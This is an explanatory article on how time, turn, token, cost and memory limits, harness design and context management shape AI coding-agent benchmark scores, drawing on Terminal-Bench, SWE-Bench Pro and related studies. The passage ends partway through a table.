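# How time limits, turn limits and context management affect test results for AI agents

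## How an AI agent is tested, and which settings surround the model

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a file search or a terminal and reading the results until it finishes. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a standard way, and usually publish the share of tasks an agent solved. That score normally appears next to the model's name, but the same model can pass or fail a task depending on settings that people choose: how long the agent can run, whether it is told about the limit, how much of its earlier work stays in view, and how much data each tool sends back.

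### One run, step by step

A small coding task shows where these choices come in. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, an agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. A fictional run could go as follows, using the mechanics that Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

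The run starts with the harness, the program around the model that runs the loop, executes tool calls, manages what the model sees and enforces limits. (Many authors call it a "scaffold" instead.) The harness combines general instructions, a list of available tools and the text of the task into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model can then write a final message or request a tool call. Here it requests a search of the code for the word "password". A turn is one call to the model, which yields one response that may contain several tool calls. Usage varies, and Bolin counts everything from a user's request to the final reply as a single turn, so the meaning of a published "turn limit" depends on the source.

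The harness runs the search, which finds 900 matching lines. The text a tool returns is the tool output, and the harness doesn't have to pass all of it to the model. In this example, it passes on the first 200 lines and a note that there are more. It appends the model's request and this shortened output to the prompt, then calls the model again. The text the model receives on a given turn is its context, which contains all the information the model has about the run so far.

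On the second turn the model opens the login file, on the third it edits the password check, and on the fourth it runs the project's tests, one of which fails. The model corrects its edit on the fifth turn and reruns the tests on the sixth. On the seventh it writes that the flaw is fixed. This message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

A script then grades the attempt by running tests on the repaired code, including one that submits an empty password. The attempt passes if all the tests succeed, and the agent's closing message does not affect the grade. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may announce a booking at the end of its run, while the grader checks the database for a reservation. Because a model's responses vary from run to run, evaluators often run each task several times and average the results.

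Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single call has room for only so many tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes, and this limit is the model's context window. The harness adds to the end of the prompt on every turn, so the context keeps growing. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, seven turns fit easily in a window of 200,000, but 100 turns fill it. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on one request.

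### The benchmarks

The best-known benchmarks for coding agents follow the same pattern with harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that nothing else broke. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and all the frontier models OpenAI checked had evidently seen some of the problems in training.

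*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, with 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories and reference solutions that average 107 lines across about four files. It has also become outdated quickly. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

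Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, from compiling software to training models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment) to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution. The maintainers revise the benchmark continually. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's supporters, lists 89 tasks for version 2.0, from November 2025, and 66 for version 4.0, from August 2026, on its page *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

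### Where the settings act

The login agent stopped by itself after seven turns. With a limit of four turns, the harness would have ended the run right after the failing test, and the grader would have marked a half-finished repair as a failure. Real limits are looser, but they differ a lot, even on one benchmark, and turns, tokens and hours do not convert neatly into one another. Deng and colleagues gave every model at most 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed up to 30 million tokens per attempt on the same benchmark. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 set a limit of eight hours for every task.

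Evaluators also choose whether to tell the agent about the limit. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, the maintainers tell the agent how long it has. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks evaluators should ideally tell both agents and human test-takers their time limit, because someone who expects to work for a day approaches a problem differently from someone who expects to work for a week. METR adds that the size of the effect in practice is unclear.

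On a long run, the harness also has to keep the context inside the window, and its rules for doing this are called context management. It may clear earlier tool outputs, leaving a short placeholder for them and keeping the rest of the history. Or it may compact the history, replacing the earlier part with a summary written by a model. Codex compacts automatically past a threshold, and McFadyen and colleagues did the same once the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. In a longer version of the login run, the 200 lines of search results would be an obvious thing to drop. If one of those lines pointed to a second copy of the faulty password check, and the agent hadn't dealt with that copy before the results were dropped, it would have to search again or miss the copy.

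The last setting is how much of the data each call returns. The search found 900 lines, but the model got only 200. If the second copy of the check was on line 640, the agent can learn of it only by asking for the rest. This may affect the final score in the same way as clearing, but clearing removes a line only after the agent has had at least one chance to read it.

### Why the score belongs to the whole setup

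Suppose two pupils sit the same mathematics paper. One has three hours and gets 80%; the other has ninety minutes and gets 65%. Nobody can tell from the marks whether the first pupil is better at mathematics or the extra time made the difference. Time is a confound, meaning a factor that differs along with the one being compared (ability) and could itself explain the difference. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues say that testing an agent with a small token budget and a single chance to submit is like giving a human expert an exam under severe time pressure.

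Agents have more possible confounds than pupils do. One can write the expected score as a function

$$S = f(M, H, L, T)$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness (with its context management and its rules on tool outputs), $L$ the limits, including what the agent knows about them, and $T$ the set of tasks. Now let one developer test model $A$ with harness $H_1$ and limits $L_1$, and another test model $B$ with $H_2$ and $L_2$, on the same tasks. The gap between their two scores splits into two parts:

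$$f(A,H_1,L_1,T) - f(B,H_2,L_2,T) = [f(A,H_1,L_1,T) - f(B,H_1,L_1,T)] + [f(B,H_1,L_1,T) - f(B,H_2,L_2,T)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model while everything else stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing the settings for model $B$. The published scores give only the sum of the two effects, so separating them requires running $B$ under $A$'s settings.

Every input besides the model can change the score a lot. Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, solved 83.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 33.8% of those in the harder version 3.0. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each pair of model and harness because the harness can also affect performance.

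Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a controlled experiment on limits, though on computing resources rather than time. The runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 used the same Claude model, harness and tasks, and differed only in how the resource limits on each container were enforced. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement of the recommended amounts, a larger difference than the gap between many adjacent entries at the top of a leaderboard. Fewer crashes explain only some of this. As the limits rose to three times the recommended amounts, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate barely moved. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so the extra resources were letting the agent use approaches that had not been possible under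 tighter limits.

A natural remedy is to give every model the same harness and limits. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does this for the harness, running all models in Terminus-2, a plain terminal harness, to make the comparison fair. Matching the settings removes the score differences caused by unequal settings, but the remaining gap between two models still depends on which settings the evaluator picked. Anthropic describes a statistics task in Terminal-Bench where some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which crashes the container under tight memory limits before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and use little memory. Their advantage under a tight limit may vanish under a generous one, even if all models are given the same limit each time.

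Scores can change substantially while the ranking of models stays nearly the same. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re fixed faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including resource budgets too small for a valid solution to finish reliably. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the order of the agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). This is reassuring about changes that apply to every entry at once, but it is not evidence about leaderboards whose entries ran under different limits.

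### What the evaluator wants to know

An evaluator should choose limits that fit what the test is meant to measure. A limit of 30 minutes per task is appropriate for testing what models get done in half an hour, but it is a defect in a test of the most that a model can do. A company should keep this limit if its product stops after 30 minutes, but not if its product works overnight.

To learn what a model can do with ample resources, an evaluator needs limits so loose that they rarely end a run. METR describes a common version of this approach, in which evaluators report the score at a practical plateau, where a larger budget adds little. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 used similar reasoning to choose its eight-hour limit. They ran the tasks with a lot of headroom and then picked a setting that did not affect the results. McFadyen and colleagues argue that safety evaluators in particular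 should care about scores at high budgets, because these scores indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve. However, some scores keep rising as the budget grows, so there is no plateau to report.

Performance at a given cost is a different question, and here the limit is part of the question itself. An evaluator can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix a score and compare the spending it takes to get there. Low budgets deserve attention in their own right, since they show what people without much money could do with a model, including people who want to misuse it. The two questions can give very different answers about the same models. On the leaderboard that Snorkel AI publishes for Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both score 58.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 57.9%. The full set of runs cost about $3,300 for Astra, $600 for Sol and $6,200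 for Fable. With money no object that is a tie, and for a buyer it plainly isn't. (Even these figures do not settle what Astra or Fable would have scored on a budget of $600; for that, somebody would have to run them with that cap.)

Finally, a company may want to know how its product will behave once customers have it. The test should then use the product's own model, harness, time-outs and context management, including the parts that hold the model back. Anthropic says in its guide that a test of an "agent" tests the harness and the model together. A uniform research harness would be the wrong choice here, even if it compares models fairly. Some limits also become requirements. In the guide's example of a customer who wants a refund, the agent has at most ten turns to resolve the request, presumably because real customers have limited patience.

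Product teams also care about consistency, which a single average doesn't measure. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³), if the attempts are independent. For customer-facing agents, Anthropic therefore suggests measuring the chance that several attempts all succeed. For tasks the product already handles, Anthropic wants a pass rate close to 100%, so that any drop after an update signals a fault.

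## Clock time, turns, tokens and money: what each limit counts

An evaluator who caps a run has to choose a unit for the cap. The choice matters because two agents with the same limit can get very different amounts of work done before they reach it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, supports seven units. The definitions below come from *Setting Limits*, a page of the Inspect manual.

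| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clock time | All time that passes during the run, including waiting | Nothing |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting, for instance for a free connection to the model or for a retry after a failed request | Background processes that keep running while the agent waits |
| Messages | Instructions, model responses and tool outputs in the conversation | The length of each message |
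| Turns | Calls to the model that produce a response | The number of tool calls in each response; failed attempts; calls that compact the history |
| All tokens | Everything the model reads and writes, including text it has already read on earlier turns | The time that tools take to run |
| Output tokens | What the model writes, including its reasoning | Everything the model reads |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their prices | The machines that run the tools |

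Inspect interrupts a run almost as soon as it reaches the clock limit, but it checks tokens and cost only when the harness calls the model, so one long response can push a run somewhat over those limits. Some evaluators have a second model monitor the agent or approve its tool calls. Inspect does not count the second model's calls toward the limits on turns, tokens, cost or working time, but the clock keeps running while the agent waits for approval. An agent with a slow monitor therefore gets less done in the same hour, and the total cost of the run, including the second model's calls, can exceed the cost limit.

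### An hour of clock time

A clock limit of $L$ seconds has room for

$$N = \frac{L}{m + g}$$

turns, where $m$ is the average time the model takes per turn and $g$ is the average time its tools take. Suppose a model takes 20 seconds per turn and its tools take 10. An hour then has room for 3,600/30 = 120 turns. If another model takes 40 seconds and its tools still take 10, the hour has room for 3,600/50 = 72. The second agent gets 40% fewer turns, and a slower server would be enough to cause this even if both agents used the same model.

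Inspect's working time excludes time spent waiting for a connection, waiting to retry a failed request, or waiting for a person to decide whether to approve a tool call. It includes the full duration of each successful request, so the slower agent still gets 72 turns.

Working time also misses work that continues in the background while the agent waits. If an agent starts training a small model in the background and its next request is then rate-limited for ten minutes, the training runs for ten minutes that don't count as working time. UK AISI warns that a run can last much longer than its working limit, and advises evaluators always to set a clock limit as well. Its example pairs 10 minutes of working time with 30 minutes of clock time. A smaller problem is that some providers don't report how long a request took. For their models, Inspect's working time includes some of the retries, so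 the same limit is slightly stricter than it is for other providers' models.

Evaluators also have to decide when the clock starts and stops. *TML-Bench* (2026) tests data-science agents with budgets of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. The clock covers reading the task, training models and writing the submission file, but not scoring. The harness records a timeout for any agent that runs over, even if a submission file already exists.

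### How machines and services use up the time

The time a model needs for a turn depends heavily on the hardware. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, measured two of Google's Gemma 4 models on the same type of machine, with four graphics processors. The model with 31 billion parameters wrote 38.1 tokens per second, and the much smaller E4B wrote 105.8. With a longer context, the large model slowed to about 35. Under a limit of eight minutes per task, it could therefore write at most about 17,000 tokens, before subtracting the time for tools and reading the prompt. The small model could write nearly three times as many, and Nguyen notes that the time limit rarely stops the small model.

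Server load also affects speed. When the large model handled eight requests at once instead of one, each request got only 17.9 tokens per second. Running eight tasks in parallel on that server therefore more than halves what each agent can write before its time is up.

Evaluators of commercial models mostly don't control the servers. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host openly available models, the delay on each request depends on prompt and response length, queues, how the provider batches requests, and the network. The same model can therefore complete more turns per hour at one host than at another.

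On Terminal-Bench 2.0 all these delays count against the agent. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, report two main causes of lost time in their logs. First, the model service has to supply enough tokens per minute for all the runs in progress. When it doesn't, requests time out and the retries use up time meant for the task. Second, tasks that share a machine also share its network connection, which slows the software downloads that nearly every task needs. (Scores were roughly 5 to 10 points higher with the time and memory limits removed, but this figure also includes agents that simply needed longer or had too little memory.)

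Anthropic has noticed anecdotally that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic has not formally measured the effect. A model's developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

The clearest measurements of latency's effect come from tests in which the environment keeps changing while the model thinks. In *RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated robot in 60 tasks with deadlines, such as pressing an emergency stop within seconds of a warning. When the simulation paused while the model was thinking, the best agent built on a general vision-language model completed 19.0% of tasks on time. When the simulation kept running, no such agent exceeded 8.2%. *CoworkerBench* (2026) cites an even larger effect from another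 benchmark, Gaia2, where one model's score on time-sensitive scenarios rose from 0.0% to 34.4% when its thinking no longer used up simulated time. These are extreme cases. A coding agent with an hour to work loses little from any single delay, though delays of ten or twenty seconds add up over a hundred turns.

One solution is to replace the real clock with a simulated one. *CoworkerBench* counts each agent's thinking as 30 simulated seconds per turn, so thinking takes at most 100 simulated minutes over 200 turns, however slow the server is. But such a test cannot show whether a model is too slow for the job. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a test of app development, uses real time but treats it as comparable only between runs in the same environment, since it varies with the hardware and the load on the build server.

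### Turns and messages

A turn limit doesn't depend on the speed of the server. But one turn may contain one tool call or ten, so 50 turns might allow an agent to read 50 files or 500. The amount of reasoning per turn also varies. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call. At that limit, a model could use 800,000 reasoning tokens over 50 turns, while a model that reasons for 200 tokens per turn would use 10,000.

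Gupta and colleagues found mixed results when they encouraged agents to put several commands into one turn on Terminal-Bench, under its time limit. It helped Google's Gemini models and xAI's Grok models. Claude models lost some of the time they saved on round trips because they reasoned more before each batch, to keep track of what state the terminal would be in after each command.

A message limit reduces the advantage of batching tool calls. If a conversation opens with two messages (the general instructions and the task), it contains $2 + T + C$ messages after $T$ turns and $C$ tool calls. With a limit of 30, the example in Inspect's manual, an agent that makes one tool call per turn reaches the limit after 14 turns and 14 calls. An agent that makes ten calls per turn completes two turns and 20 calls, and exceeds the limit on the third turn. Under a turn limit, the second agent would make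 ten times as many tool calls as the first.

### Why total tokens grow with the square of turns

A budget on all tokens runs out faster and faster as a run goes on, because the harness sends the history to the model again on every turn. Suppose each turn adds $a$ tokens, counting both the model's response and the tool output. The first turn then processes $a$ tokens, the second $2a$, and turn $k$ processes $ka$. The total after $T$ turns is

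$$a + 2a + \dots + Ta = \frac{aT(T+1)}{2}$$

For long runs this is close to $aT^2/2$, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the tokens. With $a = 500$, a 50-turn run processes 0.64 million tokens and a 250-turn run processes 15.7 million, almost 25 times as many. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) contains the same derivation, and *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same growth in agents that re-read their full history.

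The formula leaves out the instructions and tool descriptions at the start of the prompt. They add a fixed number of tokens to every turn, which matters less as the history grows. Setting $a$ to 500 is about right for coding agents. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 published coding runs by two openly available models. Tool output averaged 294 tokens when an agent read a file or ran a command and 787 when it edited a file, and the model's own text adds to that.

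The total number of tokens processed grows quadratically only while the harness keeps the whole history. If the harness holds the context to at most $W$ tokens, then $T$ turns process at most $WT$ tokens, a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns. McFadyen and colleagues used a compaction threshold of 130,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per turn, the context would reach this size only on turn 260, so compaction would never start in the 250-turn example.

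Whether a budget counts all tokens or only the output makes an enormous difference. Suppose that of the 500 tokens each turn adds, the model writes 200 and the tools return 300. A budget of 500,000 tokens then lasts for:

- 44 turns if it counts all tokens, which is Inspect's default;
- 137 turns if it counts all output but only a tenth of the input, a weighting that Inspect's manual gives as an example;
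- 2,500 turns if it counts only output, though the harness would have to compact the history repeatedly to get that far.

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of how coding agents use tokens, reports output tokens because reading input is much cheaper than writing output on a good service. Output tokens include reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic hide from users but charge for.

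Even then, the same token budget is not quite the same limit for every model, because each model family divides text into tokens differently. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) holds that token counts aren't comparable across models or providers at all, which seems too strong for rough comparisons. Kumar, who counted every model's tokens with the same method, expects the totals to be off by 10 to 20%.

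### Converting turns and hours into tokens

McFadyen and colleagues wanted to compare their large token budgets with the limits that other evaluators use. Those limits are 50 to 250 turns for SWE-Bench Pro and 10 minutes to 3.3 hours for Terminal-Bench 2.0, depending on the task, with a median of 15 minutes. No formula converts turns or minutes to tokens, so the team recorded how many tokens the agent had used in each of its own runs by the point where the published limit would have applied. It averaged these totals over tasks and runs for each model, then took the median across its six models.

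By this method, 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro come to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. The formula above gave 0.64 million and 15.7 million. The close match at 250 turns is not strong evidence for the formula, since $a = 500$ was only a convenient round number. To reproduce the measured totals, $a$ would have to be about 370 tokens per turn for 50 turns and 510 for 250. The square law therefore gets the overall growth roughly right, but if it is fitted to the 50-turn total, its estimate for 250 turns is too low.

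The growth looks different for Terminal-Bench. The shortest limit, 10 minutes, converts to about 0.93 million tokens, and the longest, 3.3 hours, to about 7.3 million, so the time increases about 20-fold but the tokens only about eightfold. One reason must be that the team stopped all its Terminal-Bench runs at 10 million tokens, so no run could contribute more than that. Many agents also probably finished long before 3.3 hours, and others may have spent much of their time waiting for a program to compile or a model to train, which uses almost no tokens.

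Other evaluators therefore cannot apply these conversions to their own tests. The figure of 7.3 million tokens depends on how fast the providers' servers were during those runs and on how the six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, worked. With faster servers, the models would have used more tokens in the same 3.3 hours. The team uses the conversions only to mark typical budgets on its charts and to estimate the gain from larger budgets.

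### What a dollar buys

To enforce a cost limit, Inspect needs each model's prices for input, output, storing text in a cache and reading it back. The cache holds prompts the provider has recently processed. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier work and charge much less for the repeated part. An agent's prompt normally grows only at the end, so almost all of it qualifies for the lower price.

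In the sample price list in Inspect's manual, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs \$2.00 per million input tokens, \$10.00 per million output tokens, \$2.50 per million tokens stored in the cache and \$0.10 per million read back from it. The 250-turn run described above, which used 15.7 million tokens, would cost about \$2.40 if the cache worked perfectly and about \$32 without a cache. With OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the cached run would cost about \$0.20. A cost limit of \$2 would therefore stop the cached Sonnet run shortly before the end but would pay for ten such runs with Luna.

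Kumar estimates the effect of caching on published runs by reconstructing each prompt and simulating an ideal cache, because the runs contained no billing records. In this simulation, an average of 98.6% of the input comes from the cache, so charging the full price for all input would overstate the cost about sevenfold. That factor falls to 4.0 if the cache works at 90% efficiency and to 1.45 at 50%. With the ideal cache, cost rises in proportion to $T^{1.23}$, where $T$ is the number of turns, so doubling the turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3 rather than four. The data exclude runs that reached their turn limit, so this relationship may not hold for the longest runs.

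Prices can also change in the middle of a run. The price schedule in *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026) doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for any call with more than 272,000 input tokens. Once an agent's context grows past this point, each remaining dollar buys far fewer tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether to report costs in dollars. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends it, provided that evaluators publish the prices they used and include the cost of tools, machines and checking the answers. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* leaves dollars out because they depend on each provider's pricing. Dollar figures are useful to buyers because they reflect that pricing, but they make it harder to track a model's ability over time, since a price cut would let the same model do more work under the same dollar limit.

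### Two limits at once

Many evaluators set more than one limit, and the run ends when the agent reaches any one of them. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), every model had at most 250 turns and two hours per task, with no separate budget for output tokens. A model reaches the turn limit first if it averages less than 28.8 seconds per turn, including tool use, and the time limit first if it is slower. For example, a model that averages 20 seconds per turn uses all 250 turns in 83 minutes, while one that averages 50 seconds runs out of time after 144 turns. McFadyen and colleagues list a cap of \$2 per attempt alongside the 50 turns that Deng and colleagues allowed on SWE-Bench Pro, so an expensive model could reach the spending cap before the turn limit.

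### Memory and processors

Two agents can have the same limits on time, turns, tokens and cost but run on different machines. A smaller processor allowance can make tools slower, which increases $g$ in the formula for clock time. Too little memory can end an attempt. Anthropic measured the effect of these allowances in its controlled experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. The cause was how its system enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowances. A container has two memory settings, the amount the system reserves for it and the ceiling at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a momentary spike above that amount could end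 an attempt. The company that runs the official leaderboard's containers lets them exceed their allowance briefly.

Anthropic then compared six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The infrastructure error rate fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%. The success rate rose by 6 points, and chance alone would produce a rise that large less than 1% of the time.

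Fewer crashes cannot fully explain why the agents scored higher. Errors fell by 5.3 points in total and successes rose by 6, but most of the fall in errors came below three times the recommended allowance, and most of the rise in successes came above it. Below that point, success rates differed by just under 2 points, well within the range of chance (p = 0.40), and Anthropic found that most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above it, more than 2 points of the rise would remain unexplained even if every avoided crash had become a success.

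Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that only work with generous resources. Two of the tasks that improved most were compiling CompCert, a large C compiler, and moving a statistical program from R to Python. More resources therefore mainly make the test more reliable up to about three times the recommended allowance, and beyond that they also make it easier.

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic's own models. The effect went in the same direction for several of them, but its size varied. Other companies' models seem to show the same trend, though Anthropic has not tested them rigorously. Anthropic also ran a smaller check on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each. Success rates again rose steadily with memory, but five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points, which is expected because these tasks need less memory.

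## When a limit ends a run before the agent has finished

When a limit stops an agent halfway through a repair, the grader records a failure, just as it does when an agent hands in a wrong repair. But the stopped agent might have solved the task with more time. Its result shows only that it did not solve the task within the limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The textbook example is a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know that these patients survived at least until the end of the trial, but not how much longer they will live.

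### How much the stopped runs can hide

Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks once, under the same limit.

| | Solved | Failed by own submission | Stopped by the limit | Possible score with more room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60 to 75 |
| Model B | 64 | 34 | 2 | 64 to 66 |

If a model solves $S$ of $n$ tasks and the limit stops $C$ runs, its score with a looser limit lies between $S/n$ and $(S+C)/n$. B is 4 points ahead on the published scores, but with a looser limit A could lead by as many as 11 points or trail by as many as 6. To take the lead, A would need to solve 5 of its 15 stopped tasks if B fails both of its own, or 7 if B solves both. We therefore can't tell which model would score higher, even before allowing for chance, which adds a standard error of about 5 points to each score with 100 tasks.

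These ranges rest on two assumptions. The first is that a run that ended by itself would have ended the same way under a looser limit, which is reasonable if the agent doesn't know about the limit. The second is that a looser limit would never turn a success into a failure, which can be wrong because an agent that keeps working can break something that was already right.

Long runs tend to succeed less often than short ones, so leaving out the stopped runs, which treats them as typical, can distort the comparison. Without them, A would score 60 out of 85, or 71%, and B 64 out of 98, or 65%. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2026) let three models from 2025 work on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified without any turn limit. They then worked out what a cap would have cut off if set, for each model, at a length that covered about three quarters of its runs. Their counts imply that 76% of the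 runs within the cap had succeeded, against 39% of the longer ones. If A's and B's stopped runs had succeeded about half as often as their finished ones, both models would end up at about 65.

A real time limit can affect agents as unequally as the one in this example. In Nguyen's experiments with coding agents, the time limit ended 12.6% of the runs by the Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters and 0.3% of those by the much smaller E4B. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single limit, because the tasks and machines differed and the large model apparently had eight minutes per task while the small one had five. But the small model rarely reached even the shorter limit. Its runs averaged 75 seconds, compared with 278 for the large model, and 97% of the small model's failures came after it had declared the work finished, so more time would have changed its results very little.

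Two versions of the large model's agent show how wide the range of possible scores can get. One solved 20 of 30 tasks, and the limit stopped 3 of its runs, so with more time it could have solved 20 to 23. The other, which had a new prompt and a shorter time limit, solved 15, and the limit stopped 11 of its runs, so it could have solved 15 to 26.

### What happens to unfinished work

Evaluators also have to decide how to grade the work a stopped agent leaves behind. Suppose that in 5 of model A's 15 stopped runs, the agent had already produced the correct result and was only checking it. A scores 60 if the evaluator gives every stopped run a zero, and 65 if the evaluator grades the work as it stands. The higher score puts A ahead of B, assuming that B's two stopped runs contained nothing correct.

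*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal agents benefit from what they saved in earlier sessions. An episode that times out or crashes scores zero and is not rerun. Most agents have 300 seconds. Agent-Zero, which divides its work among subagents, has 1,200 because too many of its runs had passed 300 seconds without completing a single task. Because of this difference, Xue and colleagues say they do not intend their comparison with Agent-Zero to determine a winner.

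Even at 300 seconds, the rule probably affects some models more than others. Kimi K2.6 averaged 258 seconds per episode, compared with 27 for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's average is so close to the limit that some of its episodes presumably timed out, and each would have scored zero however far the agent had got. Xue and colleagues attribute Kimi's long times to delays in the service that hosts it, so these zeros would be weak evidence of the model's ability.

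The agent in *ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) looks for equations that describe a measured physical system, such as a mobile robot, and can deliver several candidates. By default, a round ends after 60 turns, 3,600 seconds or \$10. The harness then evaluates every candidate delivered so far, so a valid model is still graded if a limit ends the round. (None of the 30 runs reached the cost limit; each cost between \$0.96 and \$3.38.) This approach works well when early results are usable and later work improves them. It helps less with a bug fix, where a partial edit may leave the code worse than no edit.

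If the task is to answer a question, the agent may have produced nothing to grade when it reaches the limit, so some evaluators give it a last chance to answer. In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (McCleary and Ghawaly, 2026), the model is shown how many searches it has left. When these run out, the harness withdraws the search tool and the model has to answer from what it has already found. But when the token budget in the same harness runs out, the loop simply stops.

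A limit on the grader can also lower a score. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading agent that checks another agent's work against a list of criteria. If the grader's own budget runs out, it marks every unresolved criterion as unmet. Human graders considered only about 30% of criteria unmet in the paper's main test set. This default would therefore wrongly lower the tested agent's score on about 70% of unresolved criteria if they were typical, but they are probably unmet more often than most, because evidence is harder to find for something that never happened. The grader also agreed closely with the human graders overall, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and wrongly flagged failures.

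### What very large budgets reveal

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much ordinary limits hide by setting much looser ones. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Besides Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, they used three other benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems with answers that a program can check;
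- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines;
- the hard part of HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria.

All models ran in the same simple harness, with no tools for the last two benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, which comes to almost 24,000 runs.

There was no turn cap, and a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each submission, the harness prompted it to refine the answer or try a different approach. In half of the runs, the harness also reported whether the answer was correct, and a correct answer ended the run. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Otherwise, a run continued until the model used up its tokens or a separate model classified at least three submissions in a row as equivalent. The team calls this equivalence rule the repetition guard.

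To get a score for every budget $t$ from one set of runs, the team used the formula

$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t), \qquad S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

Here $s_i$ is the best score of run $i$, $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first achieved that score, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A run that first submits a correct answer after 3 million tokens counts as 0 for smaller budgets and as 1 for budgets of 3 million or more. The average over all $N$ runs is the capability curve. The curve is valid for small budgets only if the agents would have worked the same way with those budgets.

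The formula keeps this curve from falling as models get more room, because it credits each run with its best answer even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback lowered scores on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had one.

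The table shows the average gain when the budget is raised from what other evaluators typically allow to the much larger amount used in this study. The published limits for the last two benchmarks count only output tokens, while all the other budgets count all tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
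| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
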